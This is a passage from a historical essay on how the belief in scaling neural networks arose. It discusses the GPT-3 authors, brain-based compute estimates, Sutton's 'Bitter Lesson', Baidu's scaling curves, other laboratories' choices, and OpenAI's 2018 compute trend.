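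Evidence from the time supports this recollection, unlike most of his others. Amodei was one of ten people who wrote the GPT-3 paper, which contains the sentence "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". Brown and colleagues reasoned that the training objective gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance, that a useful assistant has to pursue goals, and that a model that has read only text knows little about the physical world. They suggested learning the training objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and training on images as well.

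This doubt was about pre-training more than compute, since reinforcement learning was already among the scalable objectives in Amodei's Big Blob of Compute list. But the people closest to the strongest evidence for scaling did not conclude that a bigger version of the same model would be enough. GPT-3 had strengthened their confidence in the first two of the belief's four claims, and they remained publicly doubtful of the fourth.

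### The group that left

At the end of 2020, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Five of its seven founders had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Kaplan and McCandlish. Those who left included the project's leader and the two people who had made the prediction.

Amodei gave scaling and safety roughly equal weight when he explained why he left OpenAI. In a July 2023 conference interview, published as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more compute, with "almost no end to this". They also believed that scale would not give a model good values, and that doing so would take separate work on safety. He added that they trusted one another and wanted to work together.

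He told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that the group left because it felt that OpenAI's leaders accepted scaling but did not take its consequences seriously. By his account, scaling made safety urgent, because a technology that would keep improving had to be built carefully. He declined to detail what the leaders had done wrong.

Journalists have since described a more personal conflict. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and author of the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, reported that Amodei tried to limit Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3 and felt OpenAI denied him recognition and access to important meetings. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarizes her findings. According to Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, Amodei's sister Daniela,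 who was co-leading the language project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it, and Altman sided with the Amodeis. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing.

The GPT-3 paper fits part of this story. Brockman is not among its 31 authors, but the team thanked him for helping to run evaluations, so he was not shut out completely. The rest depends on the memories of current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, whom the Journal interviewed for an account that To Vima republished. By then the two companies were direct competitors, and each side had a reason to present the split as a matter of principle or of ego. Neither Amodei's account nor the reporting describes a quarrel over whether larger models would keep improving.

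## What theory contributed

Decades before OpenAI existed, several writers expected machines to match people once computers became fast enough. They reasoned from estimates of the brain's speed, because nobody had yet measured how neural networks improve with size. If laboratory experience produced the belief in scaling, the role of these older arguments still needs to be explained.

### Computers measured against brains

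Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a careful early estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood its job fairly well. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying these figures gives the brain's speed:

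$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He also argued that AI had improved at the rate researchers got faster computers, and had stagnated for decades because their machines were far too slow. Sutskever gave Musk much the same explanation in July 2017.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He thought a $1,000 computer would match this by about 2020.

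Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of how fast a computer must be to run a mind differ by a factor of 200. The arithmetic used to train GPT-3 equals about 100 years of one brain's activity by Moravec's figure and about six months by Kurzweil's. Neither estimate covered the computation needed for training, which was a laboratory's largest expense in 2020.

Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, used this kind of reasoning to forecast when roughly human-level AI would arrive. In a blog post in December 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, he gave 2025 as the most likely year, as he had for about a decade, and put a 90% probability on the years from 2018 to 2036. He said on Patel's podcast in October 2023 that Kurzweil's book had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and that algorithms able to use them would become increasingly valuable.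 Legg therefore came close to the scaling worldview without having trained a large network, though he still expected that researchers would have to discover those algorithms.

The same book, or one like it, had much less effect on Amodei. He told Patel in 2023 that by 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some early online writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He had always wanted to study intelligence, but when he looked at the AI of the day, he thought that what they described was far away. He changed his mind in 2012 because AlexNet worked.

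### Sutskever's ten-layer argument

Sutskever relied on the brain more than Amodei did. In December 2014 he presented his translation system at the main neural-network conference, then called NIPS, and explained why he had expected large networks to succeed. His slides on the subject also turned up in a University of Toronto course, where Guerzhoy and Sutskever (2016), in *Overview*, called the central claim "The Deep Learning Hypothesis". The reasoning runs as follows:

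1. People can recognize a face, an object or a spoken word in about a tenth of a second.
2. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire at most ten times in that interval.
3. The brain must therefore recognize the face in about ten steps, although a huge number of neurons can work side by side at each step.
4. An artificial neuron can do roughly what a real one does.
5. So some artificial network with ten layers, one for each step, can recognize the face too.
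6. Training a large ten-layer network on enough labeled examples will find the right connections, or ones about as good.

The first three steps were not new. Sutskever told O'Reilly that he had seen the argument in a paper from the early 1980s. In that decade the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that mental processes lasting up to a second can take only about 100 steps in sequence. Feldman and others argued from this that the brain must compute in parallel, unlike an ordinary computer. Sutskever used the same point to argue that a network of modest depth would be enough.

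Sutskever wrote the argument out most fully in a January 2015 blog post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, where he added a limit on width. A network with a single hidden layer can in theory compute anything, but it may need a separate neuron for every possible input, which is far too many for photographs. A ten-layer network that copies the brain needs no more neurons than the brain has, though he admitted that this might still be a very large number.

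He also gave a rule for how much data a network needs to avoid serious overfitting. If a network has N parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks. A 1984 result by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant then implies, roughly, that overfitting is slight once there are more than about 32N training examples. If only four bits of each parameter matter, about 4N examples are enough. By this rule, a network of AlexNet's size needs between 240 million and 1.9 billion examples, yet AlexNet worked well with only 1.2 million distinct photographs.

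Valiant's result guarantees against overfitting above a certain number of training examples. It doesn't cover models trained on fewer, so AlexNet did not refute it. But a researcher who treated that number as a requirement would never have trained AlexNet. Sutskever said in 2020 that the theory had turned out to be "very incomplete", because large networks often avoid overfitting even with fewer examples than parameters.

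### Where the argument is weak

The fourth step, that an artificial neuron can do what a real one does, has the least support. In the 2015 post, Sutskever wrote that his conclusion was "not scientific fact", since real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, though they might also be much less powerful.

Later work suggests that biological neurons are more powerful than artificial ones. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained networks to copy a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it. If each of the brain's ten steps required that many, recognizing a face would take 50 to 80 layers. But the networks had to match the simulated neuron's output to the millisecond, and recognizing a face may not need that much precision.

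This weakens the case for the number ten more than the general idea. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a requirement of 80 would not put perception out of reach. Sutskever noted in his post that the best object-recognition networks already had 20 to 25 layers, which suggests that ten were not enough. But he took the trend toward deeper networks as a sign that his intuition was right, because more layers allow more steps of computation.

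The claim that training will find the right connections needs different support, because evolution and childhood set the brain's connections, and neither resembles backpropagation. Sutskever had trained networks to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which a fairly small network can do if it has the right weights. Training found such weights for strings of 25 and 29 bits, but he never got it to work with 31. He thought this was because training starts from simple correlations between input and output and builds on them, and this task has none.

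He knew that theory could not fill this gap. According to Interconnects, he said on a podcast that year that no theorem implied that training deep networks should succeed, and that its success was simply an empirical fact. Yoshua Bengio, a neural-network pioneer at the University of Montreal, raised another objection in the comments on the blog post, arguing that Sutskever's reasons would apparently apply just as well to kernel machines, an older family of methods that classify new cases by comparing them with stored training examples. The post contains a partial answer, which is that such methods need an enormous number of stored examples for hard problems.

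Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would cover only tasks people can do in a tenth of a second. Translation, the subject of the 2014 talk, takes people longer. Sutskever told O'Reilly that models that could compute for more steps should do better still, and cited attention as an early example, but he had no estimate of how many steps any slower task would need.

### Which came first, the argument or the experiment

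Sutskever told O'Reilly in 2015 that the belief that a network of 10 or 15 layers could "basically solve" vision had motivated him to work with Krizhevsky on AlexNet. In his case, a theoretical argument came before the result that persuaded the rest of the field.

However, an experiment came before the argument took hold. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman recorded shortly before the pandemic, Sutskever dated his conviction to 2010 or 2011, when he "connected two facts". The first was that James Martens, a fellow student, had just trained a ten-layer network from scratch, which most researchers thought impossible. The second was that the brain recognizes objects in about ten steps. His main remaining doubt was whether he could get enough compute, and Krizhevsky's fast GPU code removed it. He said he had decided to "just assume" that real and artificial neurons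 were similar and "roll with it".

Sutskever also told Fridman that the field had lacked conviction as well as data and compute. He thought the doubters had been quite rational, since neural networks "really did not work on anything" at the time. The brain argument gave him a reason to persist when published results offered little encouragement, and to run an expensive experiment that others would not have run.

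### How Sutskever revisited the argument

In December 2024 the same conference, now called NeurIPS, gave the translation paper an award for lasting work, and Sutskever showed his old slides again. He kept the ten-layer argument but called the similarity between artificial and biological neurons the "dogma" of deep learning. He said he had chosen ten layers because that was what researchers could train in 2014. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, called this sort of theorizing "incredibly simplistic and fanciful" and singled out the assumption about neurons.

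In 2014 Sutskever had concluded that a very large network with a very large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. In 2024 he said that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to supply text. He again drew on biology, showing a chart of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes. Most mammals lie along one line and human ancestors along a steeper one, which he took as a hint that researchers might find another way to scale.

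In May 2026 he gave jurors a simpler comparison. He testified that progress in AI requires a big computer "because the brain is a big computer", with 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them (O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). If one parameter is equivalent to one synapse, the brain is about 570 times the size of GPT-3. The comparison suggests that a small computer won't be enough, but a brain-sized computer might still run the wrong program. In 2017 he had argued for hardware to Musk by comparing it with particle accelerators, so the brain may have become the more prominent reason in hindsight.

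### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew his argument from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, published on March 13, 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Sutton (2019) wrote that 70 years of research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thought the main reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers, he argued, work as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in human knowledge to get better results now. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress eventually stalls, and a general method running on far more computation overtakes their work.

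He gave four main cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What won, according to Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and ways to avoid search | Search at scale, with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical methods, and later deep learning |
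| Computer vision | Hand-designed features such as edges | Deep networks with few built-in assumptions |

Sutton thought that two methods, search and learning, could use unlimited computation. A chess program that searches works through possible moves and replies, so it can look further ahead on a faster computer. A program that learns adjusts itself on data or experience, and more computation lets it use more of either. Neither improvement requires people to understand chess or speech any better. Sutton added that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity.

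OpenAI's hand-designed Dota rewards brought the short-term benefit that Sutton described, but nobody trained the program without them for long enough to see whether they eventually did harm. Sutton's claim about the long run is harder to establish. He chose his cases after the results were known and did not look for fields where extra computation had failed to help.

Six days later Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that the image networks Sutton praised owe their success partly to human design. People designed convolutional layers to apply the same filter everywhere in a photograph because they knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. People also labeled the photographs and designed the chips, and Brooks doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Sutton had allowed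 for convolution, so the dispute is partly over how much human design a method can contain and still count as general.

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, wrote that April that whether a network needs built-in human knowledge depends on how much data it has. With enough examples, it can learn what a designer would otherwise have built in. Games such as Go suit Sutton's argument because a computer can generate as many examples as needed. When the economist DeLong (2025) reprinted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, he asked which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to apply. He granted that the lesson had held for 70 years and wanted to know what to do where it doesn't apply.

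### Sutton, Amodei and language models

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Sutton's hypothesis was "basically the same" as the one in his own earlier note on compute. They agree that cleverness matters less than researchers think. But Sutton advised researchers on which methods to study as computation gets cheaper, and didn't discuss buying a hundred times more of it at once. Amodei's list also included the quantity and breadth of data, which had a minor part in Sutton's essay. OpenAI's plans depended on the points that only Amodei made.

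Many believers in scaling quote Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton thinks the industry has scaled the wrong thing. He told Patel in 2025 that a language model learns to imitate what people write and has no goal of its own in the world. He regarded training on text as a way of building human knowledge into a system, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

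Patel put a version of this to Amodei in 2026, arguing that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built training exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded there was a puzzle, because models train on trillions of words and people see far fewer. He suggested that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, since a brain starts with structure and a language model starts with random weights. He said he did not know the full answer and guessed that it would not matter.

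His comparison is plausible, but it makes forecasts based on the brain harder. If training has to replace part of evolution, the number of calculations a brain performs in a second, or even in a lifetime, is a poor guide to how much compute the training will take.

### Why the curves are power laws

None of these arguments gives a formula, but textbook learning theory does. In its standard results, the gap between training error and error on new examples shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so a tenfold increase in data would cut the gap by 68%. In measurements, the same increase cut total error by about 40% in Baidu's speech recognition and cut the loss of OpenAI's language models by about 20%. Total error is not the same quantity as the gap, but nobody could have derived the measured slopes from the textbook result.

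Amodei admitted in 2023 that the success of scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact". He gave Patel a rough explanation, which he described as "waving my hands". He suggested that language contains a few very common patterns, such as nouns following verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale captures more of the tail. He could not explain why the improvement is so smooth, but he mentioned that Kaplan had worked on an explanation based on the geometry of the data.

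Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan published it in April 2020 as *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Imagine photographs of one face that differ only in the angle of the head and the brightness of the light. Each has thousands of pixels, but two numbers are enough to specify it, so the photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Suppose a network approximates the right answer on this surface with flat tiles, and that the number of tiles grows in proportion to its parameters, N. With 100 times as many tiles, each is a tenth as wide. A flat tile misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of its width, so the error falls to a hundredth. The loss goes roughly as the square of the error, so it falls to a ten-thousandth. For data with d dimensions in place of two, the same steps give

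$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models corresponds to a d of about 53. At that exponent, 100 times as many parameters cut the loss by only 30%.

This explains why the loss should follow a power law, and why language improves more slowly than simpler data. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation on artificial problems whose dimension they could set. For real text, nobody knows d in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from a trained network. The estimate also depends on the formula they fit. DeepMind's 2022 formula, which subtracts an estimated minimum loss, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which implies about 12 dimensions instead of 53.

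Sharma and Kaplan's explanation also came three months after the measurements, too late to have persuaded anyone at OpenAI to make them. Sutskever's brain argument came early enough, and it gave him reason to expect that a big enough network would work. But he wrote in the 2015 post that it was "impossible to predict" whether a network could solve a given problem. When he asked Musk for 5,000 GPUs in 2017, he could estimate their cost but had no way to calculate how much better a model they would produce.

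## How other laboratories read the same evidence

Five months after Sutskever asked Musk for those GPUs, researchers at Baidu published a way to estimate how much a model would improve with more data and computing. Google, DeepMind and Facebook had also seen larger networks do better, and OpenAI estimated that all three had access to far more GPUs than it did. None of these companies bet on scaling before OpenAI did, which suggests that laboratory experience alone was not enough to produce the belief in it.

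### Baidu's curves

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as training data grow. The project came out of the speech recognition work that had impressed Amodei. Greg Diamos, a co-author, recalled in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024) that Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team, had made a plot showing that accuracy followed a simple formula. Diamos said he later inherited a group of about 40 people, and they spent a year trying and failing to break the result. He misdates the paper to 2016, so the details may be unreliable.

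The team covered translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and followed the same steps for each:

1. Choose a network that had recently set a record on a large dataset.
2. Shuffle the dataset and cut subsets from it, each about twice as large as the last, across a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold.
3. Train networks of many sizes on each subset, and keep the one with the lowest error on examples held back from training.
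4. Plot those lowest errors against the amount of data.

On logarithmic axes, the middle part of each plot was close to a straight line, which means that

$$\text{error} \approx \alpha\, m^{-\beta}$$

Here m is the amount of data, α is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and β sets how fast the error falls. The last two columns below follow from β.

| Task | β | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
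|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | Error × 0.74 | About 225-fold |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | Error × 0.86 | About 36,000-fold |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | Error × 0.81 | About 1,600-fold |
| Classifying photographs | 0.309 | Error × 0.49 | About 9-fold |
| Recognizing speech | 0.299 | Error × 0.50 | About 10-fold |

A better design lowered the line of error against training data but did not make it steeper. Two quite different speech networks had slopes of 0.299 and 0.296. A four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse at predicting words than a two-layer one, but both improved at the same rate as the training text grew. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the slope, and that progress in architecture depended on "unreliable epiphany".

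The Baidu results gave a reader who cared about language a good reason to look for better designs, even though the results seem to support the claim that compute and data matter more than ideas. A good idea brings a one-time gain while the line keeps falling, but when the line is nearly flat, matching that gain takes far more data. A design that cut the error by 20% would have the same effect as training on about twice as many photographs in image classification, or about 29 times as much text in word prediction.

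The word models also began to drift above the line at about 10% of the full text collection, and the team attributed this to poor tuning. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Retuning was sensible, but tuning harder whenever a point misses the line tends to bias the results toward a line. The team also did not train a model far beyond the fitted range to test the forecast, as OpenAI later did with GPT-3.

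### What a target accuracy would cost

Hestness and colleagues advised other researchers to extend the line of error against data to the error they wanted, read off how much data that required, and then work out the network size and compute. The size of the best network grew more slowly than the amount of data. With ten times as many words, the best network had about five times as many parameters, and with ten times as many photographs, it had fewer than four times as many.

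If the compute needed to process each example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, halving the error on photographs would take about 9 times the data, 3.6 times the parameters and 34 times the compute. Halving the loss on words would take 36,000 times the text, 1,400 times the parameters and roughly 50 million times the compute. Under OpenAI's 2020 formula, halving a language model's loss would take a million times the compute, which is discouraging but far less.

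The two laboratories also disagreed about how fast to grow the model relative to its training text. In 2020 OpenAI advised growing the model much faster. Baidu had asked a different question, which network does best on a given dataset regardless of how much computation training takes, but its answer was closer to the balance between text and model size that DeepMind recommended in 2022.

The Baidu team named three limits that could stop a laboratory from following the line: too little data, computers that are too slow, and a minimum error that no model can beat. The team had already run into the second, as the study used about 50 years of GPU time, its longest runs took six weeks, and the largest models often ran out of memory. The researchers suggested that laboratories compare new designs on small datasets, since the better design should keep its lead at larger sizes. They also told chip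 designers that each faster generation of hardware would bring a predictable gain in accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, OpenAI's January 2020 paper, made the same kind of forecast two years later.

### Why Baidu made no bet

Diamos now calls the finding "a repeatable recipe for intelligence" and says that his group, Amodei in particular, understood the implications. The group's writing at the time was more modest. The 2017 paper presented the curves as a guide to "the most valuable product improvements", and Hestness (2018) titled a conference talk *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used the curves to project how much data each field would need to reach a target error, and found that language needed the most.

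Adrian Colyer, who reviewed computer science papers on his blog, wrote in a 2018 post on *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* that the findings "could even impact company strategies in some cases".

Diamos was also ambitious about hardware. He told AIwire (2016) that he hoped to see, within two decades, processors that would let a 25-megawatt system train networks at 150 quintillion operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic for training GPT-3 would take about 35 minutes. But when the interviewer asked what his research was for, he said faster training had improved products such as speech recognition.

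Baidu's management was also changing. Ng, the architect of the company's AI strategy, announced his resignation in March 2017 (Fortune, *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant*, 2017). According to China Daily (2017), Baidu had 1,300 people in its AI research group and was trying to revive its fortunes by using AI in all its businesses, under a president who had arrived that January. No public record shows that anyone at Baidu asked for a giant language model, so it is conjecture that the company lost the one executive who would have funded one.

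The evidence also gave them little reason to ask. Diamos says Baidu used language models as spelling checkers for speech recognition. A lower loss on word prediction made the models better at this. GPT-1, the first strong sign that pre-training on text would help with many other tasks, was still six months away.

Several people who knew the results firsthand went to OpenAI. Heewoo Jun, a co-author of the 2017 study, also co-wrote OpenAI's October 2020 paper on images, video and mathematics. Rewon Child, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, co-wrote OpenAI's January 2020 paper. A biography on Brave's website credits Diamos with leading people who went on to build models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The biography is his own publicity, but the moves of Amodei, Child and Jun show that Baidu's experience produced believers in scaling, or at least people willing to act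 on it elsewhere.

### Google's large models

Google Brain trained very large language models before OpenAI trained any. In February 2016, Rafal Jozefowicz, Noam Shazeer and three colleagues reported an LSTM with about a billion parameters that lowered the best perplexity for a single neural network on a standard text collection from 51.3 to 30.0. Baidu used similar networks and the same collection for its word-prediction curves. Jozefowicz soon moved to OpenAI, where he worked on the sentiment neuron.

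In January 2017, Shazeer and colleagues described a network with up to 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion. It contained thousands of small networks called experts, and another small network chose a few of them for each word. Most of the parameters were therefore unused on any given word, which kept the compute low. When OpenAI later built larger models, it chose to increase the compute along with the size.

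Google's researchers wrote about scale in terms OpenAI could have used. The 2018 paper on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, reported that larger versions did better even on tasks with only a few thousand labeled examples. In their October 2019 paper on T5, Colin Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues compared ways to use four times the compute and found that training for longer, enlarging the model and combining several models all helped. They cited Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", but because large models are inconvenient to use, they also called for research into getting strong results from models that need less compute.

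Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that Google had used a hundred times the usual compute to search automatically for a better image classifier design. Another Google team that year trained image networks on 300 million photographs and concluded that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues called that conclusion curious because a power law had fitted their own results.

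The strongest case for a missed opportunity is Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google described in January 2020. Its developers found that people rated its replies more sensible and specific as its perplexity fell. OpenAI's first scaling-law paper, published the same month, reported no such link between loss and what users notice.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who led work on the chatbot, pressed Google to release it, and that executives refused at least partly because of concerns about safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Their frustration is evidence of caution at Google, but the reported dispute was mainly over releasing a chatbot to the public, and it does not show that Google's managers thought a larger model would fail.

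David Luan, who had run engineering at OpenAI before leading work on large models at Google, gave a more direct explanation of why Google did not train something like GPT-3. He said on the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that Google Brain gave researchers credits to spend on chips, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade some 20 colleagues to give up theirs. Luan knew both organizations from the inside, but he also had a reason to blame the system because he had led the side that was behind.

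### DeepMind's different conclusion

DeepMind is the best comparison with OpenAI, because its founders had wanted to build AGI since 2010 and it also trained game-playing programs with large amounts of compute. In October 2017 it described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by self-play. Training it took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 used, according to an OpenAI estimate that Branwen cites in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

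David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, drew the opposite lesson from the one OpenAI took from Dota. He said AlphaGo Zero showed that algorithms matter much more than compute or data. He based this, reasonably, on a match in which AlphaGo Zero, playing on 4 of Google's TPU chips, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which used 48. But a saving in the hardware needed to play is weak evidence about the hardware needed to learn. Silver found that algorithms mattered by comparing two of them, while OpenAI found that scale mattered by running one algorithm at different scales.

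AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, also reflected DeepMind's preference for combining methods. It first learned by imitating human players, then trained in a league where some agents specialized in exploiting others' weaknesses. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and three colleagues had argued in the journal Neuron in 2017 that studying the brain would help researchers invent new algorithms and check existing ones.

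Branwen called this outlook the "weak scaling hypothesis." He thought DeepMind expected to invent the parts of a mind one at a time and then make each part very large. He inferred this only from the laboratory's public work, but it fits what Silver and Hassabis said.

DeepMind researchers trained networks with memory on a series of related tasks and found that the networks began to adapt to new tasks without any change to their weights. This resembles GPT-3's few-shot learning. Matthew Botvinick, who worked on the experiments, said of the effect, "it's something that just happens". The result did not lead DeepMind to look for the same effect in a giant language model.

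GPT-3 quickly changed DeepMind's plans. In late October 2020, Branwen noted that five months had passed without any comparable model, and he doubted that DeepMind or Google Brain had the conviction to build one. DeepMind trained its language model Gopher that November and December, according to the paper it published a year later. By the usual formula, Gopher took about 1.6 times the compute of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher whom the GPT-3 team had thanked for early discussions, was one of the Gopher paper's senior authors.

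DeepMind had the money, chips and skill all along, so Branwen was wrong about what it would do next, though probably right about what it had believed before. Hassabis still did not accept the strongest claim about scaling. He told Patel in 2024 that scaling had been almost unreasonably effective, but that about half of DeepMind's effort went into inventing new architectures and algorithms.

### Facebook and LeCun's objection

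Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, agreed with OpenAI more than his later arguments with the company suggest. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In June 2017 Sutskever described self-play to Musk as a key path to AGI. On this evidence, LeCun anticipated the move to pre-training better than OpenAI did in its own plans.

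LeCun objected to relying on text. He argues that most of what people know about the world comes from seeing and acting in it, and that a system needs an internal model of how the world behaves in order to plan. In October 2020 he wrote that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon. The airplanes would break altitude records, but reaching the moon requires a different approach. He later left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company that develops world models, and was still making this argument in 2026.

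Nothing OpenAI measured before 2021 could refute him, because he accepted that larger language models would do better on language tests, and the scaling laws did not show whether those improvements would lead to human-level AI.

Facebook's researchers did scale up their training. In 2018 a team there trained image networks on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using hashtags as labels, and set a new record on ImageNet. Branwen's remark that Facebook's laboratory was "irrelevant and uninterested" was therefore unfair, except perhaps as a comment on language models as large as GPT-3.

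### What could explain the difference

The best-documented difference is that OpenAI concentrated its resources. Luan described how Google divided its chips, and Big Technology reported that GPT-3 received more than half of OpenAI's compute. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that DeepMind rationed its researchers to about 50 GPUs each, though this was hearsay about a rival. But DeepMind's leaders put vast resources into Go when they wanted to, so the rationing reflected their priorities. Concentration better explains how OpenAI turned its belief in scaling into a 175-billion-parameter model than where that belief came from.

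Control of the hardware cannot be a simple explanation for the bet on scaling, because OpenAI made the bet and controlled the least. Branwen suggested that OpenAI's weakness helped, because it could not beat DeepMind by copying its approach and so lost little by gambling on another one. Emails that Musk and Karpathy wrote in early 2018 show that people around OpenAI feared this kind of defeat. But nobody at OpenAI is on record as choosing scaling for that reason, and a fear of losing to Google could have justified many other gambles.

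Already believing in AGI gave people a reason to care about a scaling curve even though extending it would cost millions of dollars and improve no product. Baidu's 2017 case for scaling did not appeal to AGI, which fits this explanation. But people at DeepMind also believed in AGI, and they read their own results differently. Sutskever and Amodei had a more specific expectation, that simple networks trained on enough data would keep learning. Sutskever had held it since he was a student, and it led him to see Dota as evidence for scale, while DeepMind's Silver saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for algorithms.

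The effect of incentives to publish new methods is harder to assess. Amodei recalled that academic researchers had to invent something to make their mark, and Sutskever said that people found building datasets dull. Yet the billion-parameter LSTM, BERT and T5 all earned their authors recognition partly through scale. The pressure for novelty may have discouraged projects like GPT-2, which simply enlarged an existing model, but no one has produced a case of a laboratory rejecting such a project for that reason.

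Chance probably played a larger part than the participants acknowledge. Amodei saw Baidu's speech results, spent ten months at Google Brain and then joined a small laboratory where Sutskever and Radford already worked. These events are documented, but their effect is a guess. Five laboratories are also too few to separate the causes, especially since the same researchers kept moving between them.

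## How the belief reached forecasters

Researchers who changed jobs carried the belief in scaling from one laboratory to another. Forecasters, who estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, learned of it mainly from publications, although several knew the laboratories' staff well. Moravec and Kurzweil had projected the fall in hardware prices to estimate when a cheap computer would match the brain. In May 2018 OpenAI published a much steeper trend that later forecasters could project.

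### "AI and compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They studied 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. When a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations needed to process one example, forward and backward, and multiplied by the number of examples seen in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that a GPU did useful work a third of the time. The two methods gave similar results for AlexNet, 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 by GPU time.

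Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the growth they found. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 18 doublings in a little over five years.

"AI and Compute" measured only the compute used to train models. It said that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but gave no figures for performance. It also said that cost would eventually stop the growth in compute, but that it would be a mistake to be confident of this happening soon.

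AI Impacts, a small group that collects evidence about the future of AI, added the figure to its reference pages the next day. Its *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) included a warning that nobody at the group had verified the calculations. Within weeks, Brockman told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

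### The critics of 2018

AI Impacts also published the two best early criticisms, both as guest posts. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years, and a government willing to spend 1% of US output, or $200 billion, would reach its limit in five or six years. Much cheaper specialized chips might add three or four years.

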